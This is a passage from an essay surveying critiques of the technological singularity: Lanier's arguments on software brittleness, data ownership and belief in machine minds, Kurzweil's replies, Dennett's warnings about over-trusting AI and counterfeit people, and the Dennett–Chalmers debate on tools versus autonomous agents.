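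Then and since, Lanier has made three separate arguments against the singularity. The first is a technical argument that hardware improves exponentially but software does not. The second is that people make technology, and calling a system autonomous hides their role. The third is a pragmatic argument that believing in machine minds has bad effects on the people who believe in them. Later events can refute the first argument, but that would not affect the other two.

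### Why software lags behind hardware

Lanier accepted that computing speed for a given price was doubling about every eighteen months, so a cheap machine might be a million times faster in thirty years. But somebody would still have to write the software to make it intelligent, and he saw no sign that people could. He thought believers avoided this problem by hoping that the software would evolve by itself. More than ten years of research on evolving programs had produced impressive isolated results but nothing that improved software in general.

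He blamed the lag mainly on what he called brittleness, meaning that software "breaks before it bends". One wrong character can stop a program. Brittleness also makes old code hard to replace, because programmers write new programs to fit its exact behaviour, and changing it can break everything that depends on it. This legacy code accumulates, and as a system grows, programmers spend more of their time on small incompatibilities between parts that different people wrote for different purposes.

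The work a program does can also grow faster than its input. A program that compares every record with every other makes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 records and about two million for 2,000. If processor speed and the number of records both double, the job takes twice as long.

Lanier illustrated this with his own laptops. Around 1990 he had a program that let him search his files by their contents. To make searches quick, it indexed all the files in advance, which took about an hour. Ten years later, on a much faster laptop, the indexing ran overnight. If speed doubled every eighteen months, the new laptop was about 100 times as fast. If the overnight run took eight hours, the job had become about 800 times as large.

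Lanier's example is poor evidence that software had stopped improving, though it does show that a faster processor need not make a whole system faster. Lanier himself explained that the capacity of hard disks had grown faster than the speed of the connection to them, which is a mismatch between two pieces of hardware. A disk that holds 800 times as much, read over a connection 100 times as fast, takes eight times as long to read. The new laptop was also indexing far more material than the old one could have held.

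Lanier had a better argument against the idea that one fast-improving program could improve all the others. Some of his colleagues imagined a neural network, a program that learns from examples, running on an old operating system until it became powerful enough to rewrite that system. Lanier replied that in every known case, a layer of a system that can change quickly cannot change very much. Germs soon evolve resistance to a drug, but they would take an immense time to evolve into owls.

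Lanier left open whether human error makes software unwieldy or whether the difficulty lies in the nature of software, and he did not claim to have proved that software must stay bad. He concluded that Moore's law would not overcome these problems without new intellectual achievements that nobody could foresee.

### Kurzweil's reply

In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", the tendency of people absorbed in today's difficulties to miss where their field is going. His main example was the human genome. In 1985 many biochemists scoffed at a plan to transcribe it in fifteen years, because it had just taken a year to transcribe one ten-thousandth of it. The work would have taken 10,000 years at a constant pace, but it takes fourteen if the amount transcribed doubles every year. Kurzweil also dismissed Lanier's use of a failed magazine forecast from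 1966.

The genome, however, has a known length. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) pointed out that travellers cannot work out from their acceleration when they will arrive unless they know how far they have to go. He was writing about the brain, where nobody knows how much remains to be understood. The same objection applies to any forecast of when software will become intelligent, because nobody has measured how much progress that requires.

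Kurzweil had more direct evidence on software. He noted that programs that land aircraft and monitor intensive-care patients are complex but very rarely fail, so complexity need not mean fragility. He invited anyone nostalgic for how responsive old computers were to try doing a day's work on one. In 1985, a $5,000 speech-recognition program had a 1,000-word vocabulary, could not handle continuous speech and needed three hours of training. By 2001, a $50 program had a 100,000-word vocabulary, could handle continuous speech and needed five minutes of training. Part of this improvement must have come from faster computers, so it does not measure progress in software alone.

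He also estimated that the productivity of software development doubled about every six years, reasoning that teams of three or four people could do in a few months what a dozen or more had needed at least a year to do 25 years before. Four people working for three months put in 12 person-months, compared with 144 for a dozen people working for a year. That twelvefold gain over 25 years implies a doubling time of about seven years, fairly close to his estimate.

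But a six-year doubling time for programmers' productivity supports much of what Lanier had argued. Kurzweil put the doubling time for hardware at about one year. At those rates, over 24 years programmers would become 16 times as productive, while the same money would buy nearly 17 million times as much computing power. Both grow exponentially, as Kurzweil said, but programmers' productivity falls further behind the hardware every year.

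Kurzweil's best reply was that Lanier had in mind programs that people write line by line, while his own field, pattern recognition, used neural networks and other methods that organize themselves in response to data. These can behave in complex ways that nobody programmed, so they can become more capable without a matching increase in brittle, hand-written instructions. He added that the brain gets its 100 trillion connections from a genome with only about 23 million bytes of useful information. He expected researchers to learn many of these methods by working out in detail how the brain operates, and he thought software for human-level intelligence would arrive around 2030.

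On this point Kurzweil was largely right. Neural networks trained on huge collections of text and code now write programs, and nobody coded that skill rule by rule. Kurzweil expected detailed models of brain regions to be a critical source of ideas, but they contributed much less. Lanier can still claim that somebody had to make the new intellectual achievements, but he can no longer cite the absence of such software as evidence.

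### AI-written code in 2026

The code these systems produce is as easy to break as any other code, so their success does not by itself end the problem Lanier described. It might even make the problem worse if people add programs faster than they can check and maintain them.

Legacy code is a good test of Lanier's argument. Rewriting a working program in another language is expensive, and users hardly notice if it goes well, so programmers tend to put it off for years. In 2026, AI wrote the code to port Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs outside a web browser, to the language Rust. Bun's developers had originally written it mainly in Zig, a newer and less common language. If AI systems can make such rewrites cheap, programmers would no longer have to live with so many old decisions, which would remove one of the main obstacles on Lanier's list.

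Porting is also unusually well suited to AI. The old program already does what the new one should do, so developers can run both and compare the results. Nobody has to decide what the program is for or whether anyone wants it. Rust helps too, because its compiler, which turns code into a working program, rejects many common memory errors. A successful port weakens Lanier's claim that people cannot escape legacy code, but it is much less informative about designing something new, where there is no earlier version to work from.

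A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan described in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, each release took about twice as much coding activity as before. At Kurzweil's rate of one doubling every six years, a 180 per cent rise would take nearly nine years and a 30 per cent rise a little over two.

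The gap fits Lanier's picture of a system in which speeding up one part moves the bottleneck to another. Somebody still has to test the code, fit it to other programs and decide what to build. The gap could also arise because AI tools lead people to save their work in smaller steps, which would inflate the count of activity, or because each release contains more than it used to. Downloads also depend on how much software people want. A 30 per cent rise in releases contradicts the strong claim that software hardly improves, but it is far below the runaway growth that an intelligence explosion would need.

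### The people behind machine translation

Accounts of the singularity debate often quote Lanier's remark "I do not think the technology is creating itself." In the book it comes from, *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), he adds that technology is not an autonomous process. He gives as his reason for believing in human agency that people who believe in it can have an economy in which they earn their own way and invent their own lives. That is a reason to want the belief to be true, or to act on it, but it does not show that the belief is true.

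Lanier gave an example from machine translation in *The Myth Of AI*. For decades researchers tried and failed to write a compact program that could translate using two dictionaries and a theory of grammar. In the 1990s a group at IBM and others succeeded with a different method. They gathered a huge collection of documents that people had translated and had a computer match phrases in one language with phrases in the other. The program then translated new documents by finding the best matches and combining them. The result was imperfect but useful, and Lanier was glad to have it.

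According to Lanier, automatic translation depends on the work of millions of translators, though the companies that offer it present it as a single clever machine. Translators have to keep supplying new examples because slang and current events change every day, and the companies collect these examples without asking or paying. People often compare workers displaced by technology to the makers of buggy whips, whom nobody needed once there were cars. Lanier says the comparison doesn't fit translators, because the service that takes away their income cannot run without their work.

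Lanier argues that civilization depends on formal benefits such as wages, savings and property. Companies might point to the free services translators get in return, but he does not think these replace formal benefits. A musician who lives from one performance to the next earns nothing on the day a child falls ill, and free translation does not make up for the lost income.

Lanier extended the same analysis to chatbots in "There Is No A.I.", an essay that The New Yorker published in April 2023. He proposed thinking of these systems as a form of collaboration between the people whose work went into them. He has always said that the algorithms are useful, but he denies that they amount to a new creature.

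The translation example shows that companies owe much more to other people's work than their advertising suggests. It does not show that an AI system cannot act by itself, because how something came to exist does not determine what it can do afterwards. Parents and teachers make a child into a capable adult, who then does things that none of them could do or foresee. AI systems also vary in how much they depend on human examples. In 2017 DeepMind produced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. People had designed the program and built its computers, but its play did not rely on the unpaid work of human players.

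Lanier's main concern is responsibility. He wrote in 2000 that machine autonomy is no different from "the abdication of human responsibility", and that treating technology as autonomous is a self-fulfilling prophecy. The trade publication NAB Amplify reports a later version of the argument, in which he says that the more people imagine AI as invading aliens, the less responsibility they take for what they have made. The warning is plausible, but people can accept responsibility for a machine without denying that it is autonomous. Owners are answerable when their dogs bite someone, even though the dogs decide when to bite, and the law could treat the owners of AI systems similarly.

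A thought experiment from *The Myth Of AI* has the same weakness. Lanier imagines cheap drones that anyone can print and send out to kill, directed in one version by teenagers or terrorists and in the other by an AI system. He argues that the difference hardly matters, because the drones do the harm and society has to control them either way. Controlling drones would help in both cases, but police can arrest terrorists, and a government can deter or bargain with them, while none of this works on a program that anyone can copy. Lanier also relied on the fact that no AI system in 2014 was good enough to run such an attack, which need not remain true.

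Human agency does not by itself refute the claim that a singularity is inevitable. Vinge argues from competition among people, each of whom has a reason to keep building. In 2001, Kurzweil denied that any particular story of the twenty-first century was inevitable. He agreed that "our destiny is in our hands", but he counted technology as part of those hands and still expected the exponential pace to continue.

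Lanier's own theory of software implies another limit on human choice. He holds that decisions programmers made decades ago for trivial reasons now constrain everyone, and that a website's design can bring out the worst in its users. A 2010 review for the RSA, a British society that promotes social improvement, complained that he neglects wider social trends and so endorses the idea that technology has agency. The complaint goes too far, because a technology can constrain people without having agency. A badly placed road can constrain drivers for a century, but people chose where to put it. Still, Lanier's account of lock-in implies that people can make a technology and later find it very hard to change.

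### Paying people for their data

Lanier's remedy is to pay the people who supply the examples. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, he said a company would calculate what it owes a person by estimating how much less its service would be worth without that person's contribution. If a translation service earns $1,000,000 a year with a translator's book among its examples and would earn $999,900 without it, the book is worth $100 a year. Most single payments would be tiny, but a translator whose work the service used many thousands of times would receive a significant sum.

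Lanier would allow companies to profit only in proportion to the value they can trace to contributors. In his view, the rest of their income comes from customers who cannot easily leave. He thinks companies under this rule would make ordinary profits of around 7 per cent.

The calculation undervalues contributions that overlap. Suppose ten translators each translated the same phrase the same way. If one withdraws, the service loses nothing, because nine copies remain. By Lanier's test each contribution is worth nothing, although the service could not translate the phrase if all ten withdrew. Economists have a standard solution, the Shapley value, which averages a person's effect over every order in which the contributors could have joined. It would give each of the ten a tenth of what the phrase is worth. Nobody can compute it exactly for millions of people, so a real scheme would need to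 use estimates, and companies and contributors would argue over them.

Lanier also suggested collective bargaining, which deals with the problem better. A single translator has no power over the company, but together they could withhold something it needs. He and Noam Nisan, an economist and computer scientist, were discussing how contributors might agree on a price near the median instead of undercutting one another.

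Lanier considered the engineering manageable but the transition much harder, because companies already have the data and users have grown used to free services. He hoped that a new industry would start differently. If designers of objects for 3D printers earned royalties and their industry did well, other industries might copy it. He also hypothesized that an ordinary person's data might one day be worth more than a poverty-line income, and proposed measuring part of its value by comparing what shoppers pay with and without a loyalty card.

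The scheme depends on computers continuing to need data from people. Lanier told the magazine that digital networks have no non-human sources of value, and that no angels or aliens supply the data. If AI systems came to learn mostly by their own trial and error, as AlphaGo Zero did, the payments would shrink just when people had fewer other ways to earn a living. The scheme would need a different justification if Lanier were wrong about the singularity.

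Jaron Lanier has not given up the idea that people could be paid for creative work in a future with AI. His website lists a May 2026 interview titled "The AI Future Where Humans Get Paid to be Creative".

### What belief in machine minds does to people

In Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. People usually conclude that a machine that passes has become more like a human being. Lanier pointed out in 2000 that the human may instead have become less intelligent. He thought this was already happening. He wrote that Americans were making themselves stupid so that software would seem smart, by borrowing money they did not need so that a simple program would give them a better credit rating.

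In the manifesto, Lanier also criticised the features in Microsoft Word that guessed what the user wanted to type, which almost everyone he asked hated. In *Jaron Lanier on Staying Human*, an extract from his book *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010), he argued that such features make more work for users and serve mainly to promote the idea that computers understand people. In 2014 he turned to Netflix's recommendations, which in his view distracted subscribers from how few films it offered. Such systems also influence the choices they learn from, so nobody can tell how much they are shaping people's tastes rather than measuring them.

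The Hannah Arendt Center's *Jaron Lanier* (2010) summarized a newspaper article in which Lanier argued that calling these programs "artificial intelligence" lowers what people mean by intelligence.

Lanier is partly right that people cannot tell whether a machine has become smarter or they have lowered their standards, but he overstates the point. They can tell when the standard is fixed in advance, as in FrontierMath, whose problems have definite answers that do not depend on what anyone thinks of computers. His doubt applies best to conversation, advice and taste, where the judge's expectations affect the result.

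He also compares the belief with religion. He argues that priests in organized religions have often made people serve the supposed needs of a god when the service benefited the priests. Translators and others who give away their data are likewise told that they are helping the AI, while the money goes to whoever owns the largest computers. This reminds him of telling labourers that they are building the pyramids for a deity.

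The extract from his book compares the singularity with the Rapture, when some American Christians expect God to take the faithful to heaven. Lanier worries that an engineer who expects the singularity soon may stop designing technology to serve people, just as a person who expects the Rapture soon may stop trying to fix the problems of this life. He was willing to hope that humanity would transcend its present condition, but over thousands or millions of years.

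Kurzweil's reply gives the comparison some support. He described evolution as moving in "a spiritual direction", towards more of the intelligence, beauty and love that people attribute without limit to God. The comparison fits Good's and Chalmers's arguments much less well, since neither promises salvation. Lanier also wrote that the living can never verify either event, but this holds only if the singularity kills everyone or moves them into computers. Otherwise, people could observe machines designing better machines.

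The belief could have all these bad effects and still be true. A prediction can enrich the people who make it and still come true. A rumour that a dam is about to burst may cause a panic and a collapse in house prices even if the rumour is correct. If Lanier had meant his examples to prove that machines cannot think, the argument would fail.

Lanier was partly defending an attitude toward AI, and he acknowledged this. In his manifesto he explained that the sophisticated way to read his argument was as a case for the "pragmatic advantage" of not believing in AI, since believers are more willing to put up with bad software. He then asked which beings deserve empathy, respect and rights, and pictured them inside a "circle of empathy" that each person draws. He said that everyone has to draw the circle somewhere, and that where to draw it is finally a matter of faith. He left computers outside,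 giving practical, aesthetic and political reasons but admitting that the choice rested in the end on his own faith.

Kurzweil asked whether Lanier would put neurons inside his circle of empathy. Computers could already imitate the behaviour of single neurons and of substantial clusters, and Kurzweil saw no stable place to draw a line between a cluster and a whole brain. He accused Lanier of assuming that a computer cannot be conscious. But Kurzweil also held that no instrument could detect consciousness without relying on philosophical assumptions. If that is right, evidence cannot settle whether a computer is conscious, and Lanier is entitled to weigh the consequences of including computers in the circle or excluding them. His examples of bad software, however, leave out the harm of excluding a being that can suffer.

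People can choose whether to include a machine in Lanier's circle of empathy, but their attitude doesn't change what the machine can do. They can test whether it can write a working program or design a better chip. Chalmers measured intelligence by behaviour alone for this reason, so his argument for a singularity does not depend on whether any machine belongs inside the circle. If people underestimated what machines can do, they would also fail to prepare for systems that turned out to be dangerous.

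In a 2023 interview about his essay "There Is No A.I.", Lanier told UnHerd that people could use the new technologies to destroy themselves. He said he differed from his colleagues in thinking that the way people describe the technology affects their ability to handle it. This view is compatible with AI systems being powerful.

Lanier's position is also closer to Daniel Dennett's than either might have expected. In his manifesto, Lanier called Dennett a cybernetic totalist and recalled debates in which Dennett described human beings as specialized computers and experience as an illusion. Lanier thought that belief in a coming singularity followed from Dennett's view of the world, but he admitted that he did not know what Dennett thought of the idea. Dennett later called the singularity preposterous, though he still held that people are a kind of machine.

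## Dennett on machines given more authority than they merit

Dennett called the singularity preposterous, but he held that people are a kind of machine and never denied that engineers could in principle build a mind. He thought they were nowhere near doing so. He expected people to hand control of their affairs to much less capable systems, which did not deserve it, long before then.

### The argument of 2015

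Dennett made this case in *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015), a short essay for the website Edge. The singularity reminded him of an urban legend because it joins some scientific plausibility to a punch line that makes people shudder, that robots will rule them. He granted the plausibility. But he thought the alarm distracted people from a nearer disaster, which could happen without faster chips or new theories. His argument has four steps:

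1. Each time people hand a task to a machine, they have a good reason. Only a fool would do long sums on paper when a calculator is faster and almost perfectly reliable, and a satellite navigation system keeps track of a driver's position better than the driver does.
2. People credit a machine that does a task well with understanding it. They are then tempted to ask it for more than its designers intended, and to trust the results.
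3. People lose skills that they stop using, so they risk becoming helpless if the machines shut down.
4. Control therefore passes, through a series of sensible choices, to machines that are "basically clueless in almost all regards".

Dennett expected the process to go far. Hand-made law, and even hand-made science, might end up next to artisanal pottery and hand-knitted sweaters.

Dennett did not explain why a series of good decisions should end badly, but one plausible reason is that the harm appears later than the benefit. A driver who uses satellite navigation benefits immediately, while the loss of map-reading skill takes years to show. Also, if every driver, ship and aircraft relies on the same satellites, society becomes fragile in a way that no single driver caused or could prevent by buying a map.

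Dennett saw nothing wrong with leaving mental drudgery to machines, as long as people didn't delude themselves about what the machines are and kept up their own skills. He thought both conditions were hard to meet. He wrote that people had already become so dependent on the internet that if it crashed, the panic could destroy society in a few days.

Dennett (2019), in *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, an extract from his chapter in *Possible Minds*, gave a biological parallel for how options become necessities. Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but primates took to eating fruit and lost the ability. The parallel also shows that dependence matters more when the supply is more likely to fail and the consequences are worse. Losing the ability did primates very little harm while fruit was plentiful, but it became deadly for sailors who spent months at sea without any.

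In 2017 Dennett told the radio programme Living on Earth that the risk was people depending too much on machines, not machines becoming autonomous and ruling people. WNYC's *Is The Concern Artificial Intelligence — Or Autonomy?*, a commentary on that interview, replied that people have always depended on tools, so a general breakdown at any time in history would have forced them to reorganize their lives. It still found his fear realistic, because a collapse of the electricity grid would throw people back into the nineteenth century without the know-how that people had then. Networks also make it possible to lose everything at once. Libraries that exist only online could all disappear together, whereas the fire at Alexandria destroyed one library.

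### Competence without comprehension

Dennett calls what these machines have "competence without comprehension", the ability to do a task well without understanding what one is doing or why. The idea runs through his book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), in which he credits Charles Darwin and Alan Turing with making, in a way, the same discovery. Darwin showed that natural selection can produce what looks like purposeful design without understanding anything, and Turing showed that a machine without any insight can solve any computable problem.

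Finding a square root is a small example. To find the square root of 2, start with a guess of 1. Divide 2 by the guess to get 2, then average the guess and the result to get 1.5. Doing the same with 1.5 gives about 1.4167, and a third round gives 1.414216, within three millionths of the right answer. A person can follow these steps without knowing why they work, and a machine can follow them without knowing anything. Dennett raised square roots in a 2019 debate with Chalmers, which the literary agent John Brockman (2019) published as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*. He asked whether anyone in the hall knew a method for extracting them. He had learned one at school, but said nobody bothers any more because a calculator has a button for it.

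Few people think a calculator understands numbers, but they find it much harder to remember that a machine lacks understanding when it talks or moves gracefully. In the 2019 essay Dennett recalled ELIZA, a very simple chatbot that dismayed its maker, Joseph Weizenbaum, by persuading people they were having a serious heart-to-heart conversation. In the debate Dennett described taking a teaching assistant to see Cog, a humanoid robot he had worked on at MIT, when its arm was clamped to a bench rather than attached to its shoulder. She shook its hand and screamed that it was alive, because the arm had elastic joints and moved smoothly.

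The neuroscientist Anil Seth made a related point at a symposium in Dennett's memory, reported in Tufts Now's *Can AI Be Conscious?* (2025). AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is much the same kind of system as ChatGPT, but hardly anyone thinks it is conscious, because it does not talk. These are anecdotes and opinions, but they suggest that people judge a machine's mind by its speech and movement, neither of which is a good guide to how far they should trust its advice.

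Dennett's own philosophy makes it hard to treat AI's cluelessness as permanent. He told the audience in Brooklyn that people are "robots made of robots made of robots". If human comprehension is made of simpler competences working together, then a machine with enough competences of the right kinds would comprehend too. His description of AI as clueless therefore applied to the systems of 2015, and it fits current systems poorly. At the Tufts symposium, the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz, who denies that current models are conscious in any meaningful way, called them incredibly smart and said that they perform at superhuman levels on many tests.

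Dennett's argument holds even if the machines are not "clueless", as long as people let them decide more than they can competently handle. This gap between authority and competence can widen even as the machines improve. People have less reason to check a system that is right 99 times in 100 than one that is right 60 times in 100, so the more accurate system's mistakes are more likely to get through.

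### The doctor who disagrees with the machine

Dennett himself raised the main difficulty for his view. In 2015 he considered Watson, the IBM system that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and asked whether patients would want their doctor to overrule such a machine when choosing a treatment that could save their lives. If Watson proved better at diagnosis than human experts, he wrote, doctors would be morally obliged to use its results, and a doctor who defied it would be asking for a malpractice suit. This obligation wouldn't depend on whether Watson could think. So relying on a machine is sometimes a duty, and a patient may die because a doctor trusted one too little.

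Maden (2024), in *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?*, quotes Dennett's warning in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* that people will overestimate how much their latest thinking tools understand and will give them authority "far beyond their competence". If people have a duty to follow a better diagnostician, Maden needs some way to tell when they have given a machine too much authority.

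In a hypothetical example, a hospital tests 1,000 patients for a disease. A doctor working alone would misdiagnose 100 of them, and a machine working alone would misdiagnose 50. If the hospital knows only these totals, it should follow the machine every time. A doctor who overruled the machine whenever their diagnoses differed would raise the number of errors back to 100.

Now suppose that 40 of the patients take a drug that the machine's designers did not allow for. The machine gets 20 of these patients wrong, along with 30 of the other 960. The doctor is wrong about one patient in ten in either group, so she makes four errors among the 40. If she decides those 40 cases and the machine decides the rest, the total falls from 50 errors to 34. The machine merits authority over the 960, but it has more authority than it merits if the hospital also lets it decide the other 40.

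Dennett's two conditions make the better arrangement possible. The hospital has to know that the drug confuses the machine, and nobody will look for such a weakness if everyone assumes that the machine understands medicine. The doctor also has to stay good at diagnosis. If years of deferring to the machine raised her error rate to one in two, she would make 20 errors among the 40 patients, and the total would return to 50. The hospital would then gain nothing by consulting her. The case for following the machine looks stronger every year partly because the doctor has got worse, so her loss of skill is hard to detect from the results alone.

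A good average may not hold elsewhere either. In a second hospital, where 400 patients in 1,000 take the drug, the same machine would make 200 errors among them and about 19 among the rest, while the doctor would still make 100 in total. An administrator who bought the machine because of its record in the first hospital would more than double the number of wrong diagnoses.

A machine has more authority than it merits when people let it settle questions that an available alternative would settle better. The alternative may be a person, another test, or a person and a machine together. On this reading, a hospital can check whether Dennett's warning applies to a machine it uses without deciding whether the machine is conscious. A calculator can also merit complete authority over long division, even though it is clueless about everything else.

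Dennett cared about more than accuracy. In the debate, a member of the audience pointed out that people often make pathological decisions and suggested that AI might make better ones. Dennett asked him to imagine being charged with a heinous crime and having to choose between a jury, a judge and an AI system. Chalmers said he would not want a judge who was hungry just before lunch, and Dennett agreed that some judges are all too human. Dennett did not say which he would choose, but the example shows why a low error rate might not be enough, since a defendant may want somebody who has to give reasons for the verdict and answer for it.

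Dennett thought machines could not yet take that kind of responsibility. He once challenged the students in a seminar at Tufts to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract in its own right, rather than on its owner's behalf. He explained in the 2019 essay that this is difficult because such a robot has too little to lose. Locking it up would barely inconvenience it, and dismantling it would not kill it if somebody had kept a copy of its software, so nobody has a reason to believe its promises. This argument does not hold in general. Nobody can lock up a limited company either, yet people sign contracts with companies every day because a court can take their money. A machine that needed money or computing power for its purposes could also have something to lose. But a company has directors who can go to prison, and Dennett is right that nobody has yet worked out what would take their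 place for a machine.

### Licences, warnings and counterfeit people

Dennett's slogan in 2019 was that people are making "tools, not colleagues". He wanted law and politics to mark the difference, and he made several proposals:

- **Licensed and bonded operators.** People who use powerful AI systems for serious decisions would need a licence, as pharmacists and crane operators do, and would have to put up a financial guarantee against the harm they might cause. Insurers, who would have to pay for mistakes, would press developers to search for weaknesses and reveal them.
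- **An inverted Turing test.** Dennett would put the judge on trial instead of the machine. Nobody would get a licence without showing that they can find a system's gaps and the points where it oversteps its limits.
- **Compulsory warnings.** Manufacturers would have to list the kinds of question that a system cannot responsibly answer, in the way that television advertisements in America list the side effects of drugs. Those who overlooked flaws in their own products would pay heavy penalties.
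- **Liability for encouraging trust.** Anyone who leads people to trust a system more than it deserves would be legally accountable. Dennett counted cute humanlike voices and manners as false advertising.

Licensing suits the hospital in the example. The inverted Turing test would, in effect, check whether the doctor can pick out the 40 patients the machine is likely to get wrong. But examiners can test only for weaknesses that somebody has already found. Licensing also does little for the public, since no government is likely to examine everyone who asks a chatbot about a rash.

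Liability rules would have to be even-handed. Dennett predicted that doctors who defied a reliable machine would face malpractice suits. If a doctor can be sued for overruling the machine but never for following it, she will follow it for all 1,000 patients, including the 40 she would have diagnosed better herself.

Dennett also admitted that his training would have a moral drawback. He called the ability to look at an apparent person and refuse to treat it as one "an ugly talent" with a flavour of racism, and he expected that even the best operators would sometimes give in and befriend their tools. *Consciousness Not Needed* (2019), a Conscious Entities blog post about the essay, argued that there was less to worry about, because people may play along with a chatbot in a contest or pretend that Siri is a thinking being, but anyone who is even half-serious can easily tell the difference.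 That was reasonable about Siri in 2019, but in 2025 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard, a former student of Dennett's, told the Tufts symposium that people had already lost the battle to detect deception by AI.

Dennett had already proposed his harshest penalty in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, which Maden also quotes. He thought the law should treat systems designed to conceal their shortcuts and gaps as fraudulent, and jail their creators for making or using an AI that impersonates a human being.

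Dennett returned to the subject in The Atlantic in *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2023), whose subtitle called making fake people an immoral act of vandalism for which companies should be liable. In a passage quoted on Crooked Timber (2023), a blog by academics, he wrote that societies have always punished counterfeiting money severely, sometimes with death, because it undermines the trust they depend on. He argued that AI now allows anybody to make counterfeit people who can pass for real in many digital settings, and compared the result to a pandemic that attacks people's capacity to reason with one another.

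Philosophers noticed an apparent conflict with Dennett's earlier work. He had long argued that a system has beliefs if treating it as a believer reliably predicts what it will do, and by that standard a good chatbot might count as a believer, not a fake. A commenter on Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* answered that whether an AI system really has beliefs is a separate question from whether it may pose as a human. That seems right, since an impostor who claims to be a surgeon has a mind, and the law still punishes him for lying about his qualifications.

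The analogy with money also implies that the ban would be narrow. A chatbot that introduces itself as a chatbot is not counterfeit, just as a banknote marked "copy" is not. The law would therefore target fraud but do much less about the over-trust that Dennett described in 2015. For example, the strangers who email Chalmers to ask whether their chatbot is conscious already know that they have been talking to a program.

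Dennett sent the manuscript to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, the night before Marcus testified to the US Senate in May 2023. Three years later, in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*, Marcus argued that faking anyone's appearance now costs almost nothing and that the law Dennett wanted had become urgent.

### Chalmers's answer

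Dennett opened the 2019 debate by saying that he agreed with almost everything in Chalmers's opening remarks except the emphasis. He said that superintelligence is possible, as is a bridge across the Atlantic, but nobody will build the bridge because it would cost too much and serve no good purpose. He made the same argument about conscious machines, saying that we don't need to make any because the world already has plenty of conscious agents.

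Chalmers called Dennett's vision of AI as a set of tools beautiful but doubted that it was realistic. A navigation program keeps the driver in control by only suggesting a route, but Tesla had already added a button that let the car follow the route by itself on some roads. Chalmers expected the same to happen in war and on the stock market, because a system that acts on its own advice is faster than one that waits for a person. On a visit to West Point, the US military academy, he had asked whether the armed forces would want to prevent superintelligence. The people there said no and added that an American superintelligence would be better than a Chinese one.

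This objection is powerful because it relies on Dennett's own premise. In his 2015 essay, each handover of a task to a machine is an offer that people cannot refuse. If people cannot refuse to let machines give advice, they also cannot refuse to let machines act on it, and they will turn tools into agents one sensible step at a time. Dennett answered that society should decide not to do this and should pass laws against it. Chalmers had helped to draw up 23 principles for AI at a conference in Asilomar, California, including one to avoid an arms race, but he doubted that such a principle would hold once America and China were competing.

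Dennett replied that autonomy means free will, and that nobody wants a car with that much autonomy. Chalmers answered that questions of safety do not depend on free will or consciousness. For his purposes, a system is autonomous if it has a wide variety of goals and the power to achieve them. Stuart Russell made the same point in a question sent to the debate, asking whether there was a middle ground between tools and conscious beings, such as a program that pursues goals in the real world without being conscious. Dennett agreed that very intelligent systems need not be conscious in any interesting way. That concession makes the choice between tools and colleagues incomplete, because a machine might be neither.

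Dennett had made a larger concession before Russell's question came up. He said engineers could try to install goals in a machine from the top down, which he thought brittle and much harder than people suppose, or let systems learn and evolve from the bottom up. In the second case, he said, "we will not be in control". If Chalmers was right that market pressure made genuine autonomy inevitable, Dennett said, people were "in for a very bad future indeed". He was reassured because he thought such machines were still far off. He put Watson at less than one per cent of an intelligent, conscious AI and said that nobody knew how to supply the rest.

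Bownds (2019), in *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, reproduced the last two paragraphs of a comment on the debate by the philosopher Andy Clark. Clark thought that Dennett and Chalmers had mostly discussed what he called passive AI minds, which learn from large datasets to meet an objective set by people, such as winning at Go. He agreed that people should be careful about what they ask of such systems and how much power they give them. He worried more about active ones, which would have only broad aims and would form their own goals by exploring their surroundings. These could become friends or enemies, and he thought they were the only machines that might be conscious in a way people would recognize. He still very much wanted to see them built, to explore what kinds of mind are possible. Dennett had argued that nobody needs such machines, but Clark's enthusiasm is some evidence that people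 will build them regardless.

### Dennett's last years

Dennett became more alarmed about AI before he died in April 2024, but not about machines taking over. In 2017 he wrote that he was not worried about a race of superintelligent agents enslaving humanity, and in 2019 he called such stories fantasies. In *Daniel Dennett’s last interview* (The Spectator Australia, 2024), his response to the idea of a conscious general AI enslaving humanity was "Yawn!" He took deepfakes much more seriously. He pointed out that his interviewer, who was speaking to him over Zoom, might be talking to a fake Dennett. He said that without new rules and laws, people would lose the capacity to trust one another, and "that could be the end of civilisation".

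Dennett had warned of danger on this scale before, writing in 2015 that society might not survive a crash of the internet. He had also written about deception. In 2019 he warned that forged recordings would make photographic evidence worthless, and that destroying a reputation for credibility is much easier than protecting one. Deception was one of several worries in his earlier work, but it later became the main one.

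Dennett's worry in the last interview also differs from the one in the 2015 essay, which was that people trust machines too much. In the interview, he worries that people will trust one another too little, which could happen even if nobody gave a machine any authority. A list of a system's known weaknesses would help a doctor decide when to overrule it, but it would not help a man tell whether the voice on the telephone is his daughter's.

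Dennett gave no new reason in the interview for dismissing a takeover. His 2019 argument relied on how much work it would take to turn Watson into an agent, but by 2024 Watson was a poor guide to what engineers could build.

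## What the record of failed and fulfilled forecasts shows

Pinker and Lanier both pointed to failed forecasts as a reason to doubt that a singularity is near. People have been predicting dates for something like a singularity for more than a century, so some of those dates have passed.

### Dates that have passed and dates still open

Fisher and Severini trace the idea to the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 he derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal output doubled, and he later extended it to human thought. He expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need to perform ten trillion operations a second to match the human brain. He thought such a machine would cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030.

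| Forecaster | What was to happen | Date | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams (1909) | Progress becomes almost vertical | By 2025 | Passed |
| Good (1965) | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | By 2000 | Passed |
| Moravec (1988) | Brain-scale computing for $10 million | Before 2010 | Passed; the hardware came |
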